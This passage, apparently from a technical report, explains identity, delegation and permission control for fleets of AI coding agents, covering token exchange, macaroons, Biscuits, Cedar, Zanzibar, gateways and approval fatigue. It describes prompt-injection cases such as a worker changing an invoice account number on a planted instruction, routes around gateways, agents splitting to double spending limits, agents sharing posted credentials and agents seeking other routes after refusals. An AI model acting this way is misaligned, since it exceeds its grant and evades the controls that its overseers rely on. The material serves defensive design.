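| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Each agent, created from a blueprint | The blueprint has the credentials for all its agents | The identity stays until an administrator disables it; the agent requests access tokens as it works | One agent, all agents from one blueprint, or sign-in for agents across the organisation |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | Each deployed agent, with its own SPIFFE ID | Google's platform, in an identity pool for a set of agents | 24 hours for the certificate; the identity follows the agent's lifecycle | Access for the agent identities that a deny policy covers |
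| AWS AgentCore Identity | Each agent, as a workload identity | A central vault, with encryption keys that the customer manages | Short-lived, with no figure in the guidance | No switch for a whole group in the guidance; permission boundaries cap each agent's role |

Microsoft's blueprint makes it easy to manage agents of one kind together, but somebody who stole its credentials could request tokens for every agent created from it. Microsoft claims that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". It is more exact in its documentation of the organisation-wide policies, which it says block sign-in and new tokens for existing and future agents but don't stop anyone from creating more agent identities. A process that already has a token may be able to continue for a while.

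Attribution in Entra also takes extra work. Administrators can filter sign-in logs for agents, but the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, don't separate agents from other applications or users. Microsoft advises combining the two sets of logs.

Google is stricter about keys. According to Google Cloud, its new agent identities differ from its older service accounts in two ways. Developers can't create long-lived keys for them, and workloads don't share an identity by default. A 24-hour certificate is still long for a fleet like the one in the example, since it could last 144 times as long as a ten-minute worker.

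AWS describes five stages of maturity. At the lowest, agents share static keys, as the 400 agents did at first. At the second, each agent has its own role, and the third adds AgentCore Identity. With any of these products, the identity belongs to an agent that somebody has set up. If that agent runs as 400 workers, the company may still have to name the workers and their tasks itself.

### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

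Kasselman and five colleagues argue in a draft that agents are workloads, and that companies can identify them by combining existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by some of the six, sums up their view: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." They had watched one proposal after another reinvent token formats and even the basic idea of a workload identity. The six have long experience of running systems based on these standards. They work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products based on the same standards.

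The IETF's workload identity working group (WIMSE) discussed the draft by Kasselman and colleagues in June. *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records broad support for the work, along with some doubts about the text. Yaron Sheffer thought it read like a "shopping list of standards" and asked when SPIFFE-style identities would be enough and when a company would also need OAuth. Justin Richer, who chaired the discussion, asked what it looks like when an agent does resemble a workload, since the approach would fit only some agents. By September the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is not yet a finished standard.

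Zhou, of Genupixel Technology, believes existing certificates don't address a problem particular to agents, whose tools can change while their certificates stay valid. For example, an agent certified to write and test code could add a web browser from a plugin marketplace and do far more under the same certificate. Zhou's certificates contain a hash of the agent's complete tool list, including each tool's version and permissions. Before granting access, a service recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if it differs. In the simpler of Zhou's two designs, verification takes about 97 microseconds.

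The delay is therefore unlikely to matter, but a person or organisation has to authorise the agent again after every change. That could mean many approvals for a fleet whose tools change daily. The check is also weaker for closed-source tools. Zhou hashes only their public description, so a supplier could change a tool's behaviour without changing the hash. The proposal stays fairly close to existing standards, since its certificate extends X.509, the format that web servers and SPIFFE already use. Kasselman and colleagues allow extra attributes in a credential, so a company could add a similar hash within their framework.

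Ganesan objects that workload identity has no place for a human approver and fits developers' laptops poorly. With the proposed Agent Authenticator, a person would sign a "mandate" listing the services and actions open to an agent and the date the permission ends. Risky actions would need fresh approval, perhaps on the person's phone. But Ganesan presents this as a way to use existing protocols, not as a new identity system, and nobody has yet built a full version. Google also combines the two positions. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* calls agent identity a "new, first-class principal type", but Google built it on SPIFFE.

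Decentralised identifiers would be a larger change. The holder proves control of the identifier with a cryptographic key and doesn't need to get it from a central authority. This could help when agents from different companies deal with one another and no identity provider serves them all. South finds that current OAuth methods work well within one organisation's systems but may fall short across several, or when an agent acts for many people at once. South also warns against separate, proprietary identity systems for agents, because developers would have to connect to each one and each would have its own weaknesses.

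A company has little reason to use names without a central issuer within its own fleet. It starts the agents and has to be able to stop them, so it needs to know which process holds which name. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents made their own signing keys, but those keys could not link a name to a process.

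## How does authority pass from a person to hundreds of workers?

A worker's identity shows which instance is calling, but it gives the worker no right to do anything. In the example, worker `7f41c09e` is renaming functions in the billing code because an engineer asked for the change and orchestrator `a20d` divided the request into tasks. The right to change that code has to pass from the engineer to the orchestrator, and from the orchestrator to the worker. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain. The orchestrator starts 40 workers a minute, so it creates 40 new chains a minute.

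### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest method is impersonation, in which each worker gets a token in the engineer's name. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a program impersonating somebody has that person's rights in a certain context and is indistinguishable from them there. The token may limit those rights to one service, an hour or a single use. But the code repository's log would show the engineer making hundreds of changes at the same time, with no sign that agents were involved.

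With delegation, the worker keeps its own identity. Its token identifies both the worker and the engineer whose rights the worker is using.

When an agent impersonates a person, the service also can't tell what the agent is unable to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent all of a patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent had identified itself as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

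Companies resort to impersonation partly because OAuth's designers had simpler cases in mind. According to the preprint *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one application then calls one service. Agents often act long after the person has left and call several services in turn, so companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to replay the person's token or fall back on broad static keys.

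Neither arrangement fits every job. An agent that cleans up old test data each night may not act for any one person, in which case it can use its own identity and permissions. An agent that takes requests from a team is harder to accommodate, because the team's members may have different permissions.

### The intersection rule

Naming both parties doesn't settle how much the worker may do. The usual rule is that its rights may not exceed what the engineer, the orchestrator and the task all allow. If U, O and T are those three sets of rights, the worker's rights W must satisfy

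W ⊆ U ∩ O ∩ T.

For worker `7f41c09e`, the sets might look like this:

| Right | Engineer | Orchestrator | Task | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the billing code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run builds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish packages | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change the payroll code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Empty the test database | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the orchestrator has the right to empty the test database and has included it in the task. The worker still doesn't receive that right, because the engineer never had it. Without this limit, the engineer could use the orchestrator as a confused deputy.

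Tallam applies the rule to chains of any length, so an agent's authority is the intersection of all the sets of rights along its chain, excluding any right that has expired. A worker therefore can't give a subworker more authority than the worker has. Narrowing authority as it passes along the chain is called attenuation.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that the person's authorisation should be "necessary but not sufficient" for whatever happens further down the chain. It rejects two simpler rules: letting every agent inherit the person's full authority, which gives each far more than its task requires, and giving every agent only the rights of its own service account, which may leave it unable to finish the work.

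The intersection can also be too small. Tymshare's compiler had to write usage statistics to a file that its customers had no right to change, so limiting it to the rights it shared with the customer would have blocked the write. Such a program needs a separate credential for its own work, and it has to use the correct credential for each action.

### Token exchange

OAuth token exchange is a standard way to get a token for one party on the strength of a token that belongs to another. The IETF published it as RFC 8693. In the example, it could work as follows:

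1. The engineer logs in and asks for the change. The company's token server gives the orchestrator a token that identifies the engineer as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
2. To start a worker, the orchestrator sends this "subject token" back to the server with an "actor token" that identifies the worker. It also specifies the service and the permissions that the worker needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this worker may act for this engineer. The subject token can list permitted actors in a `may_act` claim, but it can't name workers that don't exist yet. The server could instead have a rule that accepts any worker registered by this orchestrator.
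4. The server works out the rights to grant and returns a new token.
5. The worker's harness attaches the new token to its calls to the service.

The contents of the new token, without its signature, might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "tokens.build.example",
  "sub": "engineer@build.example",
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "scope": "billing:read billing:write",
  "exp": 1791382330,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://build.example/worker/7f41c09e",
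    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://build.example/orchestrator/a20d"
    }
  }
}
```

Each field is called a claim. The issuer, `iss`, is the token server. The subject, `sub`, is the engineer, whose authority the worker is using. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept the token, so the package registry should refuse it. The scope lists the permissions, which here are to read and change the billing code. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970 and comes to 14:12:10 UTC on October 7, 2026.

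The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the worker. The `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the orchestrator. If the worker started a subworker, the subworker would become the outer actor and the other two would each move one level inwards, so the earliest actor is always the most deeply nested.

The standard defines these fields but doesn't require the server to apply the intersection rule. Jones and colleagues suggest a limited scope and a short lifetime to reduce abuse, and leave the rest to each company's policy. A server could follow the standard and return a token as broad as the one it received. It could also leave out the `act` claim and issue an impersonation token, because the standard supports impersonation as well as delegation.

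Requesting access to several services at once can grant more rights than anyone intended. If the orchestrator asks for read and write permission on the code repository and the test database, the request covers both permissions on both services, even if the worker only needs to read the database. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

The sample is also a bearer token, since it has no claim that binds it to the worker's key.

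### Can a service take the whole chain into account?

The code repository receives the orchestrator's name along with the worker's, but the standard doesn't let it use the orchestrator's name to decide access. A service making that decision "MUST only consider" the top-level claims and the current actor, which here is the worker. Earlier actors, such as the orchestrator, are "informational only".

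If the security team learns that orchestrator `a20d` has been following planted instructions, the standard still does not allow a repository to refuse the worker's token on the grounds that `a20d` appears in the nested claim. The company has to use other controls, for instance by having the token server refuse further exchanges for `a20d` or by revoking the tokens that `a20d` has already passed on.

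South wants the service at the end of a chain to cryptographically verify the entire path back to the original user. Nested `act` claims don't make this possible. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that the presence of earlier actors' names in a token doesn't mean the latest issuer independently authenticated those actors. The issuer may have copied the names from a token that another organisation issued. This matters less within one company, where the same server may have issued every token in the chain.

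If the server narrowed the scope at every exchange, the final scope reflects the whole chain, and a service such as the repository can enforce it by checking only the last hop, without identifying the orchestrator. But from the last hop alone, the repository can't detect an exchange that failed to narrow the scope. It also can't apply a rule that depends on the path, such as accepting changes to the billing code only from workers that a certain orchestrator started.

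Some services misidentify even the last hop because they treat the OAuth client ID, which identifies a registered application, as the agent's ID. McGuinness notes that one registration can cover many agents. In the example, all 400 workers could have the same client ID.

McGuinness's draft would require every `act` claim to state which organisation's naming system the actor's name belongs to, and it recommends a label for the kind of actor, such as an AI agent. It also recommends that services check the subject and the current actor as a pair when security matters, and it lets companies set their own rules about earlier actors. It does not settle whether a given actor should be allowed to act for a given person, so companies must still decide that themselves or agree on it with one another.

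### Macaroons

Token exchange requires a call to the server for every new grant, but macaroons let the orchestrator narrow a credential by itself. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the design in *Macaroons* (2014).

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or recover the key from the value.

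Suppose the code repository has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with identifier *id* and the caveat c₁, "only the billing code". It computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and gives the orchestrator *id*, c₁ and s₁. To start a worker, the orchestrator adds a caveat c₂, "only files in the invoices folder, until 14:12:10". It uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

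The worker receives *id*, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but not s₁. When the worker makes a call, the repository starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks that the call satisfies both caveats.

The worker can't remove c₂, because a macaroon with only c₁ needs the signature s₁, which the worker doesn't have and can't recover from s₂. If the worker changes the wording of c₂, the signature the repository computes will no longer match s₂. But the worker can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key, for instance to give a subworker read-only access.

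Because a call has to satisfy every caveat, adding a caveat can only reduce what the macaroon permits. A worker gains nothing by adding one that allows access until 18:00, since the existing limit of 14:12:10 still applies. The caveats produce an intersection of permissions without anyone calculating it. The caveats include the engineer's own limits only if the repository or the orchestrator has written them in.

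The protection depends on the orchestrator keeping s₁ secret. If it leaves its own macaroon in a folder the workers can read, any of them can use that macaroon's broader permissions.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The repository might need fresh confirmation from the staff directory that the engineer still belongs to the billing team. The worker must fetch this proof and send it with the macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues regard these third-party caveats as their main innovation.

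The macaroons paper claims no advantage over older public-key systems except efficiency and ease of adoption. Only the target service can verify a macaroon, because only that service has the secret key K. If the company gave K to a gateway so that it could check calls too, the gateway could also create macaroons. Macaroons also reveal little about the chain of delegation. Anyone who held the signature s₁ could have added the caveat c₂, so the final signature doesn't show who did.

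Macaroons also lack a formal standard. Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them and calls the library that serves as an informal standard "quirky". OAuth servers can still use macaroons as access tokens by encoding the usual OAuth fields, such as scope, audience and expiry time, as caveats.

### Biscuits

Biscuit tokens keep the idea of restrictions that a holder can add but not remove, and replace the shared secret with public-key signatures, which anyone with the public key can verify. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes a first version that combined several signatures into one. The developers found this complex to implement and to audit, and proposed a simpler scheme for version 2, which a copy of the project's notes on RustRepo sets out:

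1. The token server writes a first block with the basic rights and a new public key, and signs it with its own private key. It sends the orchestrator this block and the private key that matches the new public key.
2. The orchestrator creates another pair of keys. It writes a second block with the worker's restrictions and the new public key, and signs the block with the private key it received.
3. The orchestrator gives the worker both blocks and the latest private key, but not the earlier one.
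4. The worker presents the token. The service verifies the first block with the server's public key, finds in it the key that verifies the second block, and so on to the end.

The worker can add a third block with the key it has, but it would need the private key that the orchestrator kept to remove the second block.

Any service with the server's public key can verify a Biscuit, so one token can cover all three services a worker needs. The worker can narrow the token to a single service before each call, so that service can't use it at another.

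Biscuits also have a common language for restrictions. A macaroon's caveat is a string of bytes, and each company has to decide how to write and test it. Clever Cloud found this awkward and gave Biscuit a logic language based on Datalog, in which rules derive conclusions from a list of facts. Two services that support Biscuit can interpret a restriction the same way, provided they use the same names for resources and operations.

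### Online or offline for 400 workers?

At three services per worker, the example needs 120 exchanges a minute, or two a second, which adds little to the fleet's tool calls. Shorter token lifetimes increase the load. With a lifetime of one minute, which Jones and colleagues use in one of their examples, 400 workers need 1,200 exchanges a minute, or 20 a second. Starting all 400 workers at once also requires 1,200 exchanges at once.

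With macaroons or Biscuits, the orchestrator computes a few hashes or signatures for each worker and doesn't have to call the issuer at all.

| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the rights | The token server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Calls to the issuer for a new worker | Three in the example | None | None |
| Who can verify the credential | Services that trust the token server | The service with the secret key | Any service with the issuer's public key |
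| Grants the issuer knows about | All of them | Only the original | Only the original |
| Record of earlier actors | Nested `act` claims | None, unless a caveat includes one | None, unless a block includes one |
| Status in October 2026 | Proposed Standard of the IETF | Published design without a formal standard | Open-source project with its own specification |

The issuer can't track tokens that the orchestrator derives offline. It has a record of the token it gave the orchestrator, but not of whether the orchestrator then derived 400 narrower ones or 4,000. It can't refuse the next worker or count how many workers are active. A service receives a derived token only when someone uses it.

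Caveats also limit each copy separately. Suppose a macaroon allows its holder to run 100 builds, and the orchestrator derives 400 macaroons from it, one per worker, without changing that number. If the build system counts builds per worker, the fleet can run 40,000 with valid credentials. Zhu and Wang's ledger solves the same problem for spending, but only because every action passes through it. The build system would likewise need to keep one total for all macaroons derived from the same original.

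Token exchange gives the company a record of every grant but not of every copy, because a worker can pass a bearer token to another agent without contacting the server. OpenAI's agents did this with the credentials they posted on their message board. Binding the token to a key makes this harder, whichever delegation method the company uses.

South recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems, and Macaroons or Biscuits for decentralised networks in which agents delegate to one another as they work. The example fleet is centrally managed, and two exchanges a second is a small load in return for a complete list of grants. Offline attenuation becomes more attractive when workers start subworkers in large bursts, or run where they can't reach the token server. A company could also use exchange to give each orchestrator a token, then let the orchestrator narrow it offline for its workers.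 The register would then depend on the orchestrators to report every worker they start.

Token exchange does not link the new token to the old one, so revoking the engineer's token doesn't automatically revoke the worker's. Offline tokens are even harder to revoke, because the issuer has no record of which ones to revoke.

### Proposals made for agents

A January 2025 preprint by South and colleagues extends OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth. Their design uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token identifies the person. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The person then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when that permission expires. A service that trusts the login provider can check all three.

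The engineer's signature is stronger evidence of consent than a token server's record, but signing 40 times a minute is impractical. The engineer could instead sign one delegation token for the orchestrator. The fleet would then need token exchange or offline attenuation to pass that authority to the workers.

The OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025 recommends explicit delegation instead of impersonation, with narrower rights at each hop. It doesn't define a protocol, and it lists delegation from agent to agent among the open problems.

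Tallam's *Authorization Propagation*, a company preprint from May 2026, sets out seven requirements but not a complete design. The requirements include giving agents their own limited identities and making each grant explicit, limited to the workflow and auditable. A single record should cover the workflow from the first request to the final result. If someone later finds an unauthorised access, the company should be able to trace every result that drew on it.

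Tallam illustrates these requirements with bugs from a working business platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a gateway was supposed to restrict a user's session to a particular workspace. When it couldn't apply the restriction, it continued with the user's general access. Engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. In another, the software reported that a user had successfully entered a workspace even though it hadn't set up the restriction. Tallam doesn't give figures for how often such faults occur.

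The same paper reviews a proposal by Prakash for tokens that bind a delegation to a particular call. The proposal uses ordinary signed tokens for one hop and Biscuit tokens for longer chains. Tallam reports that the test versions rejected all 600 attempted attacks and that verification took 0.049 milliseconds. This suggests that the cryptography is fast enough for a fleet. But Tallam finds that no existing proposal meets all seven requirements, and doesn't know whether companies could combine several without creating new faults.

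Token exchange is the only approved internet standard among these. McGuinness's profile is an individual draft that will expire on November 1, 2026, unless somebody renews it. Biscuit has been a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, since 2025. It has a specification and implementations in several programming languages, but it is not an IETF standard.

### What a valid chain does not prove

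Suppose worker `7f41c09e` reads a bug report that contains a planted instruction to change the account number printed on invoices, and the worker makes the change. Its token is genuine, the token's audience is this repository, and its scope includes changes to the billing code. The permissions of the engineer, the orchestrator and the task all cover such changes, so the intersection rule permits this one, even though the engineer asked only for functions to be renamed.

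The chain shows whose authority the worker used and what limits came with it, but not whether the action served the purpose for which the engineer gave that authority. For example, the scope `billing:write` allows a worker to write a new account number as well as a new function name.

A narrower scope would help up to a point. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks. Software can enforce resource limits reliably because resources are usually separate things that a company can list. Open-ended tasks are hard to reduce to a list of permitted operations. Ordinary language describes them better but is too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. South and colleagues therefore want to enforce limits on resources and use language mainly to help people write those limits.

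If the orchestrator sets the task's limits and has read a planted instruction, it can give the worker any right that it and the engineer both hold. The task then no longer narrows the intersection. A rule that the company has set in advance for renaming jobs would be harder to influence.

Tallam gives an example of permitted steps that together disclose too much, even without a planted instruction. An analyst asks for a summary of the liabilities that could change a company's valuation. One agent collects the documents and another combines them. Each agent may have permission to read its documents, but the combined summary could still reveal something the analyst has no right to know. If the collecting agent instead lacks access to a restricted memo about a large liability, the analyst could receive an incomplete summary that looks complete, even though every access was valid.

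Researchers have tried to tie permissions more closely to purpose. Tallam cites PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues that derives the expected tool calls from a task description and tracks where the values in each call came from. It completed all the harmless test tasks and raised a warning in every test with a planted instruction. Such a system might detect that an account number from a bug report does not belong in a renaming job. A request to "fix the billing bug" would be harder to handle because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent may find out which resources it needs only after starting work.

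## How are permissions set and checked for hundreds of agents at once?

The intersection rule requires a person or a program to write a set of rights for each task. For employees and ordinary services, an administrator writes roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "release engineer", and everyone who holds it gets all of them. This works when the administrator knows in advance which jobs exist.

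In the example fleet, the orchestrator creates 40 tasks a minute. If each task needs three of the 12 services, there are 220 possible combinations, and more if permissions also separate reading from writing or the billing code from the payroll code. Nobody will write a role for each combination. The likely result is a single role that covers every task, which gives each worker as many rights as the shared key did.

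### A ceiling and a grant

People and software can divide the work of setting permissions. The security team sets a ceiling for each agent program, the most that any copy of it may ever do. For each task, software computes a narrower grant under that ceiling. The ceiling for `refactor-worker` might allow it to read all code, change any code except payroll, and run builds. One copy, worker `7f41c09e`, would get a grant to change files in the billing folder and run the billing builds until 14:12:10. The team might revise the ceiling a few times a year, while the software computes 40 grants a minute.

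A grant can also shrink while the agent works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose developers tested it under certain market conditions. If the market moves outside those conditions, the agent may have to trade in smaller amounts, ask a person first, or only make recommendations. The ceiling on its authority and the policy stay the same, and the agent can regain its authority later. Shajari, an independent researcher, tested the design only with simulated trading.

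Planted text could influence a grant, depending on how the grant is computed. Among the systems Zhou and Zhang compare, Conseca derives its rules only from material that somebody has marked as trusted. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Progent checks conditions on each tool call and requires approval before a grant can expand. In the example, an engineer's request could count as trusted, but a customer's bug report could not, so the worker may use the report to find the faulty file but not to add that file to the grant. With a plan-based system, a planted instruction might lead the agent to ask for more than it needs, and the ceiling then limits the damage.

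### One tool call through a gateway

The decision point is the component that determines whether an action is allowed, and the enforcement point lets the action through or blocks it. One decision point can serve many enforcement points. A gateway is an enforcement point between the agents and the services they use.

Suppose worker `7f41c09e` wants to change `billing/totals.py`:

1. The worker's harness sends the request to the gateway with an access token and proof that it holds the matching key. The gateway checks both and identifies the worker and the engineer.
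2. The gateway asks the decision point whether this worker, acting for this engineer, may change this file. The decision point evaluates the company's policy and answers.
3. The gateway compares the request's parameters with the grant. The file is in the billing folder, so it passes. A file in the shipping folder would fail here, even though the ceiling allows it.
4. The gateway obtains a credential for the code repository and attaches it to the request. The worker never receives this credential.
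5. The repository makes the change. The gateway records the worker, the engineer, the decision and the result, and passes the result back.

South notes that the gateway can also work with older services not built for agents, by exchanging an agent's token for the simple API key that such a service requires. AuthZEN, a working group at the OpenID Foundation, is standardising the question and answer in step 2, which should let a company change its decision point without rebuilding every gateway.

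Riskier actions may need stricter permissions. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes permissions that cover one exact action, including its target and parameters, and that work only once. An agent with permission to shut down a test machine can't use it to shut down a production database, and two agents can't use the same permission at the same time. The gateway marks the permission as used before it obtains the credential, and checks that the policy is still current before it sends the request. If the response is lost, the permission stays marked as used, because the action may have taken effect.

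In one test, 32 simultaneous calls with the same permission produced one change and 31 refusals. In another, the policy was deliberately permissive, and the gateway carried out a harmful action exactly as approved. All the tests ran on one computer against a mock service. In the example, issuing a permission for every exact action would mean 288,000 permissions an hour, so a company would probably reserve them for actions such as publishing packages and use task grants for the rest.

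A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. He and Yu list direct connections to services, credentials in a command shell and inherited tokens among the routes around it that a company has to find and close. The gateway also has to recognise what a call does. *CATP* (2026) describes a tool that checks coding agents' calls before they run. The paper found that Claude Code edits files with a tool called "Write", while OpenAI's Codex edits them through a shell command and reports the tool as "Bash". A rule that restricted only "Write" would miss every edit by Codex.

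### Rules or relationships?

The decision point needs a policy it can evaluate. One approach is to write rules in a special language and keep them outside the services' own code. Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision point, uses a language called Rego. Cedar is a newer language from AWS. In Cedar, two rules for the example might be:

```
permit(
  principal in Program::"refactor-worker",
  action == Action::"ChangeFile",
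  resource)
when { resource in principal.taskFolders };

forbid(
  principal in Program::"refactor-worker",
  action == Action::"ChangeFile",
  resource in Folder::"payroll");
```

The `permit` rule lets any refactoring worker change files in the folders for its task. The company's software fills in `taskFolders` when it registers each worker, so one rule covers all 400 workers and any new ones. The `forbid` rule is part of the ceiling. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` always overrides a `permit` (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). If a misled orchestrator added the payroll folder to a worker's list, Cedar would still refuse changes to that folder.

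A mistake in one rule could affect the whole fleet at once. Cedar's designers therefore kept the language simple enough for software to compare two sets of rules mathematically. If an administrator rewrites the rules and accidentally changes their effect, the software finds a request that one set allows and the other refuses. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego.

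Such engines evaluate each request separately, so they can't easily account for what an agent did earlier. They also can only allow or deny a request. Tallam would add other outcomes, such as pausing the agent, changing the request's parameters, asking a person or undoing an earlier action. Tallam suggests keeping an existing language for individual requests and building the rest around it.

Relationship-based systems store facts about who is connected to what. The best-known is Google's Zanzibar, which Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, described in 2019. In its notation, the record

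`folder:billing#editor@task:0193#member`

means that every member of task 0193 may edit the billing folder. Another record makes worker `7f41c09e` a member of the task. If the worker crashes, the company replaces only the membership record, and the new worker gets the same access. General rules can add that every editor is also a viewer, or that a file inherits the permissions of its folder. To answer a question about one file, the system follows these connections from the file to the worker.

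At the time of the paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion such records for services that included Drive, Photos and YouTube. It answered more than 10 million queries a second on over 10,000 servers, a far larger load than the example's 80 checks a second, and had been available more than 99.999% of the time for three years. Over a week, the median time for the most common kind of check peaked at about 3 milliseconds, and the 99.9th percentile peaked at about 93 milliseconds.

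But the example fleet changes its permissions much more often, relative to how often it checks them, than Google did, where queries to read permissions were more than a hundred times as frequent as queries to change them. If each new worker needs four records and the company deletes them when the worker ends, the fleet makes 320 changes a minute, or one for every 15 checks, so stored answers go out of date sooner. Tallam would use a Zanzibar-style system for the more stable permissions, such as what the engineer may do, and work out the rights of each delegation chain separately.

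The two approaches overlap. OpenFGA is an open-source system based on Zanzibar's design, and Cutler and colleagues rewrote two of its example policies in Cedar. The larger practical difference is that Zanzibar stores the relationships itself, whereas an application that uses Cedar has to supply the relevant facts with each request.

### Old permissions and new content

A system that keeps copies of its permissions in many places risks using an old copy. Pang and colleagues call one result the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, then asks Charlie to add new text to the document. If the server that handles Bob's next request uses a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read the new text.

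Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service gets a zookie from Zanzibar and stores it with that version. Zanzibar ensures that Bob's removal has an earlier timestamp than the zookie. Whenever someone asks to read that version, the service sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use permissions at least as recent as the zookie's timestamp, so they always include Bob's removal.

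Checking every request against the latest permissions would also work, but it would need slow communication between distant data centres. With zookies, a local copy is enough for most requests. The same problem could occur in a fleet if a company removed a worker's access to the billing folder and then put customers' bank details there. Zookies would protect the bank details, but the worker might still be able to read older files for a short time.

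### Actions that are safe only separately

Even with up-to-date permissions, a system that considers one request at a time can approve two actions that together cause harm. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three machines, or nodes, and needs at least two. One agent gets permission to drain the first node (take it out of service), and another gets permission to drain the second. Each approval is sound by itself, because three nodes are running and two would remain. If both agents go ahead, only one node remains and the service fails.

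KedgeFlow's exact, single-use permissions don't stop several agents from together draining too many nodes, even if each agent drains only the node it has permission to drain, and does so only once. He and Yu leave this problem to future work. They believe that solving it requires shared reservations, and that the service must check how many nodes are available in the same step as it removes one. If the service checks first and acts later, another agent can drain a node in between.

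Shared budgets have the same weakness, as with the agent that doubles its spending limit by splitting in two. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a common limit if each checks only its own spending, however carefully.

One remedy is a single ledger, which *HiMAP-Travel* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses for agents that plan different days of the same trip. The ledger checks the shared budget and records the spending in one indivisible step, and it prevents two agents from choosing the same venue. When the ledger rejects a choice, it returns the reason and the agent tries again.

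The company can instead give each agent a fixed quota, as long as the quotas add up to no more than the total. If the 400 workers may run 4,000 builds between them, each could have ten. Workers then don't have to check a ledger, but a worker that needs 12 builds has to stop at ten even if the others have hundreds left.

Locks suit resources that only one agent should use at a time. To solve He and Yu's problem, a lock on draining nodes would have to last until the drained node was back in service. Otherwise, a second agent could drain another node as soon as the first agent finished. Locks held that long can leave other agents waiting, as they did at Cursor.

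In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), an agent must reserve enough of its budget to cover the most an action could cost before it sends the request. If a crash or lost connection leaves the outcome unknown, the reservation stays in place, and the agent gets the money back only with proof that nothing happened. This keeps spending within the limit but leaves some of the budget unused.

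*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) extends the idea from money to risk. Each action that is hard to undo draws on a budget shared by the whole fleet, so the system can refuse an action it would otherwise allow. For example, each of the 400 workers might have permission to delete one test table, while the budget allows only ten deletions an hour across the fleet.

All of these methods require someone to recognise the shared limit in advance. A minimum number of nodes is easy to state as a rule, but it is much harder to set a numerical limit on how much several individually harmless documents reveal when an agent combines them.

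### How much can people approve?

A company might want a person to approve any action that the rules can't settle. If only 1% of the example's 80 calls a second needed approval, reviewers would receive 0.8 requests a second, or 2,880 an hour. If each request took ten seconds, eight people would have to review them continuously. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so refusals could add to the total.

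People also stop reading the requests, which is called approval fatigue. The largest measurements of it come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One request in each tester's session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the example, each of the eight reviewers would reach 50 requests in just over eight minutes.

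Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands and let the other 116 through. The testers may have cared less about the damage because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Other research supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure.

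Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But approving a plan for every worker in the example would still require 2,400 decisions an hour. An engineer could instead approve the orchestrator's overall plan, and software would compute each worker's grant from it. The gateway would then have to enforce those grants, because the engineer wouldn't see the individual calls.

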